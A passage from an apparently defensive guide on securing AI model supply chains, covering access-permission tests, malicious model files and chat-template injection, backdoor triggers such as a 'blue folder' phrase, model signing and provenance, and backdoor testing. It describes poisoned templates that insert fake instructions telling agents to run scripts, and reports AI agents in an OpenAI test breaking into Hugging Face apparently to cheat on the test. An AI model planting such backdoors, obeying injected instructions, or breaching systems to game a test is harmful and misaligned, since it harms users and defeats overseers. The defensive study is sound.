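The support company has little reason to aim for SL5, since anyone can download the model it started from. Its transcripts are more attractive to thieves than its weights. The 2024 levels measure resistance to theft, so they do not cover poisoning by an attacker who plants 200 false conversations. The 2026 draft is more useful here because it covers integrity as well as secrecy and includes a model's inputs among the assets that need protection.

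### Testing the permissions

An administrator may fill in the table correctly but misconfigure the systems. The most direct test is for every identity to attempt every action that the table forbids. Trying to read, add, change and delete in each of the table's 35 cells makes 140 attempts, of which 11 should succeed and 129 should fail. The company has to test separately that only the right identities can use each signing key or approve a version.

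A program can run these tests every night on disposable files, so that a forbidden deletion does no damage if it succeeds. It should also check that permitted actions still work, because a system that refuses everything would pass a test of only forbidden actions. Further tests should cover expired credentials, connections from a training job to the internet, and attempts by one job to read another's files.

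Someone should also test the access controls from outside the company. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend a free tool from Anyscale that checks whether a Ray cluster's ports are open to the internet. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. These tests would include whether the chips block the host from accessing their memory and whether they reject unsigned code.

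These tests cannot find every indirect permission. A researcher who is blocked from changing an evaluation report might still be able to edit the script that writes it. To find such routes, the company can list who can change the code that each program runs, then follow the links from one identity to the next.

Access logs show what happens between tests. A program can compare each successful action in the logs with the table and alert someone to any that the table does not allow. The logs also show which rights nobody uses. If the evaluator has permission to delete checkpoints but has not used it in 90 days, the company should probably remove that permission. The company should ask the owner first, because some rights are needed only once a year, such as the right to restore a backup after a failure.

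### What the restrictions cost researchers

Researchers often need to try an idea quickly, and approvals slow them down. If a company's dozen researchers each request access five times a week and wait two hours each time, they would wait up to 120 hours a week in total, although they could do other work during some of that time. To avoid the delay, they might also start sharing passwords or copying data to laptops, which would make the company less secure than before.

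Strict rules are easier to accept if they apply only where they matter. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves, where all code must be tested and signed before it runs, but they support rapid prototyping elsewhere on the network. The support company could likewise give researchers an experimental cluster with public or invented conversations and no route to the registry. If four in five requests concerned only this cluster and software granted them automatically, waiting would fall to at most 24 hours a week.

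Experiments on invented data will sometimes give misleading results, so researchers will still need the real transcripts for some work. The company can grant access for a day at a time and log it. Any checkpoint from the experimental cluster should stay there. If an experiment works, the researcher submits the code for review and a separate training job repeats the run with approved data. Repeating a small fine-tuning run may take a few hours of computing, but repeating a very large run could be too expensive, so the developer of a large model would have to apply the strict rules from the start.

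Some protections require almost no work from researchers. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, for example, automatically applies network isolation, authentication and access control to every Ray cluster that customers create. Two-person approval is harder for the support company, because it has only two release engineers and couldn't release a model while one of them was ill. It could train a third person, and let one engineer alone restore an earlier approved version in an emergency.

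## Opening model files from outside safely

Downloading a model only copies its files to a disk. The danger begins when a program first opens them, because in some formats opening a file runs instructions that its author chose. The company in the running example should therefore treat the first opening as the point where its open-weight model crosses the trust boundary, and should open the files on a machine where malicious instructions could do little harm.

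### Why loading a model can run code

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and some of these instructions call functions. A legitimate model file might call a function that creates an array, then fill the array with weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file. The machine-learning library PyTorch uses pickle inside its own model files, which often end in .pt or .bin, so these can carry the same risk.

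Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two PyTorch models that the security company ReversingLabs discovered. Loading one opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model, and both had apparently been online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a real campaign.

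Formats that don't use pickle can have the same problem. Keras, another machine-learning library, has its own format and a "safe mode" meant to restrict unsafe loading. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw from early 2025 that let a Keras file run any code on loading, even in safe mode. Hugging Face added a detection rule for the flaw, but other scanners on the site still missed files that exploited it weeks later.

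The safetensors format stores only tensors (arrays of numbers) and a header that lists each tensor's name, type, shape and position. It has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader has nothing to run. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the loader also rejects a file whose listed tensors do not fill it exactly. This prevents an attacker from appending a hidden program.

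### What a safe format does not cover

A model needs more than weights to run. Digregorio and colleagues point out that weights-only files shift trust to the model's architecture, custom layers, preprocessing code and software libraries, which users must still obtain separately.

The loader is one such program, and a malformed file can exploit a flaw in it. An article reposted by SoylentNews describes one such flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. A crafted model file could make Ollama leak the contents of its memory, possibly including access keys and other users' conversations. The flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers, and version 0.17.1 fixed it. The file was in GGUF, a format that also stores weights as data instead of code. GGUF is popular because one file holds everything needed to run a model, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors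 at the Inference Level*.

That single file includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Many programs that run GGUF models execute the template in a restricted engine, so the template cannot reach the operating system directly. But it can add text the user never sees. For example, a template could tell the support model to skip the identity check whenever a customer mentions a blue folder, without any change to the weights. Models in safetensors format carry a template too, usually in a separate file. Staff can at least read a template, which they cannot usefully do with weights.

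An adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a larger model's behaviour, comes in the same formats as a full model, so a pickled adapter is as dangerous to load as a pickled model. An adapter's configuration file usually names its base model, and some programs download that model automatically. An engineer who checks only the adapter could therefore load a base model that nobody has checked.

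Some repositories also include scripts to support an unusual model design or make the model easier to start. Running a script gives its author whatever access the user has, regardless of the weights' format.

### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The instructions told users to run a script, which on Windows downloaded and ran a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials.

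The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that identified the malware, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained nearly identical scripts.

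Download counts and likes are therefore weak evidence that a model is genuine. An engineer looking for OpenAI's model would have been safer following a link from OpenAI's website than choosing the top result on Hugging Face.

### The scan of 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

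Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Each file had a Windows program appended after the weights, in a part of the file that GGUF loaders never read. The chat templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November, but on 26 November Mir2k changed them so that the model would begin every reply with a command. A user who copied the command and ran it would start the hidden program, which gives an attacker remote control of the machine.

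The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents. If a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the trigger phrase as "What is", which many ordinary questions contain.

Nobody knows how many people the attack harmed. The title of Düzgün's post refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person can download a file several times. Loading any of the five models did not by itself run anything malicious, because the user or an agent still had to run a command. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template that would trigger it.

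Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face has since disabled the five repositories. Faisal also reports that the count had reached 2,807 by 28 November, and that a copy of one timdedid model was still available in Ollama's public library.

One scan on one day found these five malicious models, so five should not be read as the total on Hugging Face. The scan could not find repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the fake OpenAI one. It looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so it would have missed a backdoor in the weights. Digregorio and colleagues tested a much smaller set of PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face and found 23 malicious ones.

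### The order of checks

The company can reduce these risks with six steps, starting with the ones that do not require opening the model.

| Step | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the exact version | Files that change after review | Anything malicious already in that version |
| Inspect the format without loading | Pickle files, scripts, hidden bytes, suspicious templates, files of the wrong size | Well-disguised code or instructions |
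| Scan | Known malicious code | New attacks |
| Load in an isolated process | Attempts to connect to the internet, start programs or read other files | Code that waits or detects the test |
| Convert to a safe format | Code and hidden data stored with the weights | Backdoors in the weights |
| Admit | Later jobs that would use an unchecked copy | Whatever all the earlier steps missed |

**Pinning** means requesting one fixed version of a repository instead of whichever is newest. The company should record the version's identifier and the digest of every file in it. If the developer signs its models, the company should also check the signature then. Someone who pinned a Mir2k model on 25 November would have kept the clean template, but also the program hidden after the weights.

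**Inspection** can be as simple as checking a file's size. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that was presented as a language model but contained only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. A real model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, so a size check would have exposed the fake. Inspection should also list every script in the repository and calculate where the weights end, so that staff can see whether anything follows them. Staff should also read the chat template or replace it with one the company wrote.

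Scanning takes few resources, but the company has to wait for the result. By the time someone discovered the fake Qwen2 model, it had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet run. A gate that fails closed should treat an unfinished scan as missing evidence and keep the model in quarantine.

The company should **load the model in isolation**, in a disposable virtual machine with no network access and no passwords. The loading process should be able to read only the model's files and write only to one output folder. Without network access, a reverse shell cannot connect to the attacker, and the script in the fake OpenAI repository could not have downloaded its malware. The company should also run a few test questions through the model there, because some attacks start only when the model processes an input.

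**Conversion** copies only the tensors into a new safetensors file. If malicious code ran during loading, it could have changed the weights or the output file, so the company should inspect the converted file before using it and reject the model if it noticed any unexpected behaviour. If the developer already publishes a safetensors version, the company should download that one and never open the pickle file. Neither route removes a backdoor from the weights, so the company still has to test the model's behaviour for one.

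During **admission**, a separate job computes new digests, copies the converted model and its reviewed template into the approved store, and records the results of each check. Training jobs should load models only from that store. Each adapter and each new version of the model needs the same six steps.

These steps would take the company little time, because it probably changes its base model only a few times a year. Researchers who want to try many models need a quicker route. They could open these models on the experimental cluster, and the company could run the full checks only on those they want to use for real work.

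### Reading a file or watching it load

A static scanner reads a model file without running it and looks for known attacks or for functions not on an approved list. Dynamic analysis runs the file and monitors what it does to the machine. Digregorio and colleagues built a dynamic tool, RE-MOAT, based on the idea that models from the same library behave very similarly while loading. A harmless model might read its own file and reserve some memory, but it does not need to connect to a remote server.

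RE-MOAT monitors system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. The researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then checked each new kind of action by hand. This gave them a list of 4 to 21 expected actions for each library and phase of use, such as loading or answering questions. RE-MOAT starts monitoring just before the library loads the model, stops just afterwards, and reports any action not on the list.

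RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in the first test. Four used a Keras flaw that was not yet public, and the researchers had not adjusted the lists for any of the attacks. This is encouraging because a static scanner often needs a new rule for a new technique.

The researchers then collected 88,789 model files from Hugging Face and analysed the 77,974 that could run without additional software. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious. Nobody inspected the other 77,951 by hand, so this test shows that RE-MOAT raises few false alarms, but not how many malicious files it misses.

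For a direct comparison, Digregorio and colleagues ran six tools on 334 files from an earlier study. They disagreed with the earlier researchers about what counts as malicious, so they reported results under both sets of labels. They labeled 59 files as malicious, while the earlier researchers had labeled 80.

| Tool | Method | Missed, new labels | Missed, earlier labels | False alarms, new labels | False alarms, earlier labels |
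|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scan | 8.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| Fickling | Static analysis and restricted loading | 0% | 0% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loading | 0% | 0% | 26.5% | 20.5% |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Restricted loading | 0% | 0% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| ModelTracer | Watches loading | 28.8% | 47.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| RE-MOAT | Watches loading | 0% | 26.2% | 0% | 0% |

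The disagreement concerns 21 files, 18 of which only print a message or do something similar. Digregorio and colleagues reclassified them as harmless because they do not damage the machine. The earlier labels are arguably more useful to a company deciding whether to admit a model, because a model file has no good reason to carry a test payload and the company loses very little by rejecting one that does. Under those labels, RE-MOAT misses about a quarter of the malicious files, although the researchers say it could also monitor printed messages.

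Even the perfect score under the new labels comes from only 59 malicious files. A tool that misses 5% of such files would still have about a one-in-20 chance of catching all 59 (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). The static tools also had an advantage, because the malicious files had been available for some time and the tools' developers had already added rules for these attacks. The tools probably miss a larger share of new attacks.

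PyTorch's weights-only mode raises false alarms because it is designed to block any file that contains more than is needed to load weights. If it blocks a harmless model, the company can look for a safetensors version or convert the file in isolation. A 42.5% rejection rate may be acceptable to a company that wants only the weights.

False alarms would be harder to accept if someone had to investigate every alarm. Suppose researchers at a larger company download 200 models a year and the tools perform as they did under the new labels. ModelScan would wrongly flag about 25 of them, and Fickling about 85. If malicious files were as common as in the large Hugging Face test, about one in 3,400, the researchers would encounter one roughly every 17 years, so almost every alarm would be false. The real risk may be higher, because attackers copy the names of models that people are looking for.

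RE-MOAT's running time should not be an obstacle. On a laptop, preparation took at most about 2.3 seconds and monitoring added at most about 3.2 seconds, on average. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst could add support for another library in one or two working days.

A more serious limitation is that malware can check whether it is being analysed and stay inactive if so. Digregorio and colleagues do not claim that RE-MOAT resists this, and they knew of no model files on public sites that had tried it. But HiddenLayer reports that the program behind the fake OpenAI repository checked for virtual machines and sandboxes, and Faisal reports similar checks in the Mir2k program. Both programs ran outside the model loader, but people who target Hugging Face users clearly know the technique. The company should therefore keep the machine isolated and convert the file even when monitoring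 finds nothing.

Watching a model load would also have missed the November attacks, because loading those files did nothing unusual. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files either, according to ThreatRoundup. Düzgün's scanner, which reads templates and looks for hidden bytes, was suited to finding these attacks. But it would not help against a new Keras flaw, which RE-MOAT might catch, so it makes sense to use both.

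### Did the July breach alter hosted models?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems while OpenAI was testing their ability to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions, according to the company's timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

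Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). Hugging Face made a stronger claim about its own container images and software packages, saying it had verified them as clean. According to the later timeline, as reported by Schneier on Security, the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

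The best available evidence suggests that the breach did not change hosted models. But *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents had obtained some write permissions, and warns that negative findings cover only the logs and machines that investigators examined. The agents also seem to have wanted to read files, not change them. Another attacker might have used the same access to try to poison a popular model.

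The company can keep using Hugging Face, but it should not treat a file's presence there as proof that the file is safe or unchanged. If it has a copy of the open-weight model from before July, it can download the same version again and compare the two digests. For a model it first downloaded after the breach, it would need a digest or signature that the developer published elsewhere.

The breach also began with an outside file, a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing system. One involved a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset. From the machine processing the dataset, the agents collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company could face the same problem if it downloaded a dataset that came with a loading script. It should choose a version stored as plain text or tables, or run the script in the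 same kind of disposable machine it uses for models and copy out only the resulting text.

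## Detecting tampering with models through hashes, signatures and provenance records

After the company admits the open-weight model to its approved store, someone could still replace the file there, or any checkpoint the company trains from it. The company can defend against this in steps. A digest reveals changes to a file, and a shared key or a signature protects the digest. A public log can then expose signatures that nobody authorised, and a signed training record connects the model to its data and code.

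### Digests and shared keys

A digest check accepts a model file *A′* only if its hash *H*(*A′*) equals the recorded digest *d*, so an attacker who can also change *d* can bypass the check.

To prevent that, the approving and loading programs can share a secret key *K*. The company puts the digest in a manifest *M*, a small file that can also hold the model's name and version, and computes a tag from the key and the manifest:

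*t* = HMAC(*K*, *M*) = *H*((*K* ⊕ *a*) ‖ *H*((*K* ⊕ *b*) ‖ *M*))

HMAC stands for hash-based message authentication code. Here *a* and *b* are fixed public constants, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The loading program recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. An attacker without *K* cannot compute a valid tag for a changed manifest. The manifest contains the model file's digest, so the tag also protects the model file.

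Modelstamp, Dhekne's Python library, supports both methods. It saves each model with a manifest that records the file's size and digest, the Python version and the versions of certain libraries, and it adds a tag if the user supplies a key. When loading a model, it checks the tag, the size and the digest, then compares the library versions before deserialising the file. A wrong tag or digest stops the load before a pickle file can run any code. A changed library version only produces a warning by default, so the company would have to choose the stricter setting to make it stop the load.

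### Eight ways to tamper with a saved model

Dhekne tested Modelstamp against eight kinds of tampering. In the table, a "tagged" manifest has an HMAC tag, and a "pair" is a model with its manifest.

| What the attacker does | Result | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the model but not the manifest | Rejected: digests differ | — |
| Edits the digest in an untagged manifest | Rejected: digests differ | — |
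| Replaces a tagged pair with an untagged one | Rejected: tag missing | — |
| Replaces the pair and tags it with an untrusted key | Rejected: tag invalid | — |
| Replaces the model and its untagged manifest together | Accepted | Requiring a tag or signature |
| Edits the model's identity details in an untagged manifest | Accepted | A tag or signature over the whole manifest |
| Uses the shared key to tag a replacement | Accepted | A public-key signature |
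| Restores an older pair with a valid tag | Accepted | A trusted record of the current version |

All eight outcomes matched Dhekne's predictions. But Dhekne wrote both the library and the tests, so while the results show that Modelstamp behaves as documented, they don't measure how many real attacks it would catch.

Missing tags are easy to mishandle. An attacker who cannot forge a tag can still delete it, and a program that checks tags only when it finds them would then load the replacement model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes signature checks for KServe, a widely used system for serving models. In the proposal's strict mode, a missing signature or a crashed verifier would stop the model from starting, just as a mismatch would. An attacker who controls the storage could use this to keep new copies of the service from starting, a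 trade-off Kliukovkin considers acceptable.

Editing a model's identity details can do harm even if the model file is unchanged. For example, someone could relabel an experimental checkpoint as the support model, and a release engineer who relied on the label would approve the wrong file.

The shared key is a bigger problem for the company. If ten serving machines verify tags, all ten need *K*, and an attacker who takes over any one of them can create tags that the other nine will accept. If the company later finds a bad model with a valid tag, it cannot tell which key holder created the tag.

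### Signatures and the keys behind them

A public-key signature solves this because the release engineers sign the manifest with a private key and the serving machines hold only the public key, which is enough to verify the signature. An attacker who takes over a serving machine can misuse it but cannot sign a model for the others.

The company still has to protect the private key. It can keep the key in a hardware device that signs on request and never reveals it, so an intruder who gets into an engineer's laptop cannot copy the key. The intruder could still ask the device to sign something, which is a good reason to require two people to approve each release.

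If a key leaks, the company should remove it from the list of trusted keys. Modelstamp makes this easier by letting users give each key an identifier and rejecting manifests with an unknown identifier. But every genuine model signed with the leaked key will then fail verification too. To sign the genuine models again, the company needs a record of their digests that the thief could not have altered, because the old signatures no longer distinguish real models from forged ones.

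### One signature for the whole model

A language model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file, the tokenizer and a chat template. If the developer signs only the weights, an attacker can change the template without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates such an attack and finds that signing the entire release and verifying it when the model is used would prevent it. The paper adds that people who share models on open sites rarely do this.

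OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for signing all of a model's files together. The signing program computes a digest of each file, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). It stores the result in a separate signature file, so the model's own files don't change.

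The signature file has three layers. The innermost is a statement that lists each file's name and digest. An envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds what the verifier needs to check that signature, such as a certificate or public key. The verifier checks the signature first, then recomputes the digests and compares them with the list. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, notes that someone who uses only some of the files can verify just those. This helps when a repository offers the same model in several formats.

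The verifier should also reject files that the manifest does not list, because an attacker could otherwise add a script without changing any signed file.

### How long hashing takes

Modelstamp hashes about 310 MiB/s in one process, so it would need about seven minutes to hash a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, which is about 140 GB (140 × 10⁹ ÷ (310 × 2²⁰) ≈ 431 seconds). Dhekne measured this rate on files of up to 1 GiB that the computer had already read once, so a first read from a slow disk could take longer.

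SHA-256 processes a file block by block, and each result depends on the one before it, so several processes cannot share the work on one digest. They can work in parallel if the model is split into several files, each with its own digest. With 32 equal files, eight processes can hash the model in about 54 seconds, provided the disk can deliver almost 2,500 MiB/s.

For a single very large file, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of it separately. A Merkle tree can then combine the portions' digests into one. With four portions, the final digest is

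*r* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁ ‖ *d*₂) ‖ *H*(*d*₃ ‖ *d*₄))

If only the third portion changes, the program has to recompute only *d*₃, *r* and the digest of the second pair. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) ran this kind of hashing on graphics processors and authenticated models up to 269 times faster than its baseline on an ordinary processor. Sentry can also compute a digest for each layer of a model. If the company fine-tunes only the last few layers, it could use these digests to confirm that the others still match the open-weight original.

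Parallel hashing does not help when the disk is the bottleneck. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 GB to a disk limited to 125 MiB/s. Rereading the files afterwards to hash them added 53% to the time, or about 20 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, because the processor could keep up with the download. The company should therefore compute digests during the download and use parallel hashing only for files already on a fast disk.

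### Signing with an identity instead of a stored key

A developer can also sign without keeping a private key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for models:

1. The developer, or the program that runs the training job, logs in through an identity provider.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity and expires soon afterwards.
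3. The signing program signs the manifest with the new key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.

The log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. The signer no longer has a long-lived key to lose, but anyone who takes over the signer's login can sign as them. The company would need to protect that account as carefully as it would a key.

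Anyone can get a certificate for their own identity, so the verifier has to specify which identity it expects. For Granite models up to version 4.2, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* instructs users to check for the identity granite.preview@ibm.com. Without this check, a malicious copy that an attacker signed with an unrelated email address would pass verification.

In the PoisonGPT demonstration, a security company altered an open model so that it gave a false answer, then uploaded it under a misspelled version of the developer's name. Google argued in 2023 that signatures would make such attacks detectable, because the model would either fail verification or be traceable to the attacker. Failed verification is realistic if users know the developer's real identity, but tracing the attacker is less certain because an attacker can sign with a throwaway account.

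The log's main benefit is exposing signatures the company did not intend. Suppose a rogue employee signs a checkpoint with the company's release identity and sends it to a customer. With an ordinary key, the company might never find out. With Sigstore, the signature appears in the log, and a program that compares the log with the registry's approvals can flag any entry without a matching approval. The log does not block the signature, so it protects the company only if someone monitors it. A company that doesn't want outsiders to see when it signs models can run a private copy of Sigstore, which OMS also supports.

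### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, according to its *granite 4 bets big on small models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signed each model with the uploader's identity.

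What a signature proves depends on who signs the model and when. A signature made at upload does not reveal changes an insider made between training and upload, so CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue just before publishing them, so the "Signed" badge on Meta's Llama 3.1 confirms that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. A user would need other evidence that they match Meta's original.

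How users get the public key matters too. NVIDIA gives a web address for downloading its certificate, and an attacker who controlled both that address and the model files could replace the certificate and the files together. The company using the model should download the certificate once, confirm it through another channel if possible, and keep its own copy.

Signing models is more common than checking their signatures. Kliukovkin finds that operators still have to set up verification by hand when a serving system downloads a model. A signature on the original weights does not cover a quantised version made by someone else. For the support model, the company can check the developer's signature if there is one, then sign its own converted and quantised files. If the developer signs nothing, the company's signature can still show that a file is the one its staff inspected.

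### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature remains valid after the company discovers a problem with the model. Suppose version 11 of the support model contains the blue-folder backdoor and version 12 does not. An attacker who can write to the storage that the serving machines read from could replace version 12 with version 11 and its genuine signature. This is called a rollback attack, and a longer key or a better hash function would not prevent it.

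One defence is to include the version number in the signed manifest and have each serving machine refuse anything older than the newest version it has accepted. The company should also store the newest accepted version number outside the machine, because restoring the machine from a backup could reset the local copy. If release engineers need to return to older weights in an emergency, they can sign those weights again under a new, higher version number.

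If an attacker blocks version 13 of a model from reaching a machine, the machine will keep running version 12 without triggering an error, because the version number doesn't indicate whether a newer version exists. The release engineers could publish a short signed notice every day that names the current version and expires after 48 hours. A machine that stops receiving valid notices would alert someone.

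Kliukovkin adds that an attacker could substitute a different model signed by the same identity. If the company's engineers also sign an internal model that drafts legal letters, that model would pass the signature check on the support machines. The proposed KServe check would therefore compare the signed model's name, and its version where available, with the expected ones.

Alternatively, the serving configuration can specify the exact digest of the model to load, which rules out old versions and other models. Anyone who can edit the configuration can then choose the model, so the configuration needs the same protection as the release key.

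### Recording how a model was made

A signature identifies who vouched for a file but not which data and code produced it. For that, the company can use an attestation, a signed statement about the training run. The in-toto project's format, set out in in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, is the same one that OMS uses for its list of files. A statement for the support model could contain:

| Field | Example |
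|---|---|
| Subject | Support model, version 12, with its digest |
| Predicate type | Build provenance |
| Predicate | The service that ran the job, the version of the training code, the settings, and the digests of the base model and dataset version 8 |

The predicate is the claim about the subject. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software builds, defines a standard predicate for provenance. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this predicate covers who ran the build, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables, and the digests of everything the build depended on.

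Google's 2023 post proposed applying SLSA to models by treating training as a build and the training data as a dependency. Google saw no need for special extensions, although it wanted better ways to describe datasets and pre-trained models. SLSA's build levels would apply to the company's training runs like this:

| Level | What SLSA requires | What it means for training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | The training job can write its own record, which may be incomplete or false |
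| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | The service that runs the training job writes the record, not the researcher |
| 3 | The service isolates runs and keeps its signing key away from the user's code | A researcher's training code cannot forge the record or interfere with another run |

Level 3 matters most against insiders. If the training job could use the signing key, a researcher could train on other data and have the training code sign a record naming dataset version 8. A shared Ray cluster would not meet level 3, because Ray does not isolate jobs from one another.

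A provenance record can be accurate even if the training data was poisoned. But once the company learns that dataset version 8 contains the 200 invented conversations, staff can search the records for that version's digest to find every model trained on it, then search again for models built from those. Without the records, they would have to rely on researchers' memories and file names.

### Why a training claim is hard to check

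An outsider can check a claim about a software build by repeating the build. If the published package differs from the rebuilt one, something is wrong. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that more than 96% of packages in a recent version of Debian, a Linux operating system, are identical when built twice in deliberately different environments.

Repeating a training run usually gives slightly different weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can affect the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give different answers. Accelerators add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, and each training step builds on the differences from the step before. Changing even one bit of the weights changes their digest, so a mismatch between the digests of two runs would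 not show that the company had lied about its data.

The company could reduce the variation by fixing the random seeds, library versions, hardware and order of operations, though this can slow training. The outsider would also need the transcripts, which the company cannot share, and enough computing power to repeat the run. Outsiders might be able to repeat a few hours of fine-tuning, but few could repeat the original training of a large model.

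Accepting small differences would leave room for tampering. Liu and Tsai measured this for quantisation, a much simpler step than training, by comparing the harmless differences between computing environments with deliberate changes to the weights. Changes spread evenly across the model could go undetected if they affected up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million weights in a seven-billion-weight model. Their statistical test also did not detect a targeted change to the part of the model that represents words.

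Quantisation can be made exactly reproducible. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised GGUF models on Hugging Face, and none recorded enough about its computing environment for an outsider to repeat the work under their protocol. They then tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories, but could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they worked out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, which precision the publisher had used for each part, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor. A compiler setting that gave identical results on all the platforms they tested made the model's predictions slightly worse, raising perplexity by 0.06%.

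The company should therefore record these settings when it quantises the support model, so that a second machine can repeat the step and compare digests. For training, the company will mostly have to trust the service that wrote the record.

### Signed models that are unsafe

A signed model, like the contractor's signed transcripts, may still be poisoned. CoSAI accepts in its paper that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but it also claims that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That does not follow, because a signature could help establish that a developer released a harmful model.

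Signing makes safety testing more useful. If a company tests a model and an attacker then swaps the file, the test results don't describe the model customers are using. A signed digest lets the serving machines confirm that they have the file the company tested. The company can also sign the test results and link them to the same digest.

A release engineer who sees a "Signed" badge may assume that someone has tested the model, and so check it less carefully than they should. The registry should therefore display the signer's name and the test status separately, for example "Signed by NVIDIA; backdoor tests not run".

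## Testing a trained model for planted behaviour

Someone has to test the support model itself to find out whether it gives out account details when a customer mentions a blue folder, because neither a valid signature nor a training record shows this. The attacker has chosen the one condition that triggers the behaviour, and Microsoft (2026) calls detection inherently challenging because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions.

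### Why ordinary evaluation finds so little

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three particular tokens in a row. There are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, so a tester who tries a million at random has about a one in a billion chance of hitting the right one. Longer prompts help only a little. A prompt of 1,002 random tokens contains 1,000 overlapping three-token sequences, so trying a million of these prompts raises the chance to about one in a million.

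Real test questions are more likely than random text to contain a trigger that is an everyday phrase, such as "blue folder", but the failures it causes can barely change the average score. If three of 10,000 test questions contained the trigger and the model failed all three because of it, its score would fall by only 0.03 percentage points.

A trigger may also work only some of the time. If it works one time in ten, a tester who asks each question once will miss it 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues asked each question 32 times when testing their poisoned agents, which would reduce the chance of missing such a trigger to about 3% (0.9^32 ≈ 0.034). Their attack succeeded more often in larger models, so a clean result on a small model would not show that a larger one trained on the same data is also clean.

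### What each kind of test needs

Better tests rely on some assumption about the attacker to narrow the search.

| Test | Access it needs | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the trigger | Usually the weights | The trigger is simple enough to search for, and the tester can recognise the bad output |
| Inspect activations, the values inside the network as it runs | The weights and software that records these values | The trigger changes the values in a recognisable way |
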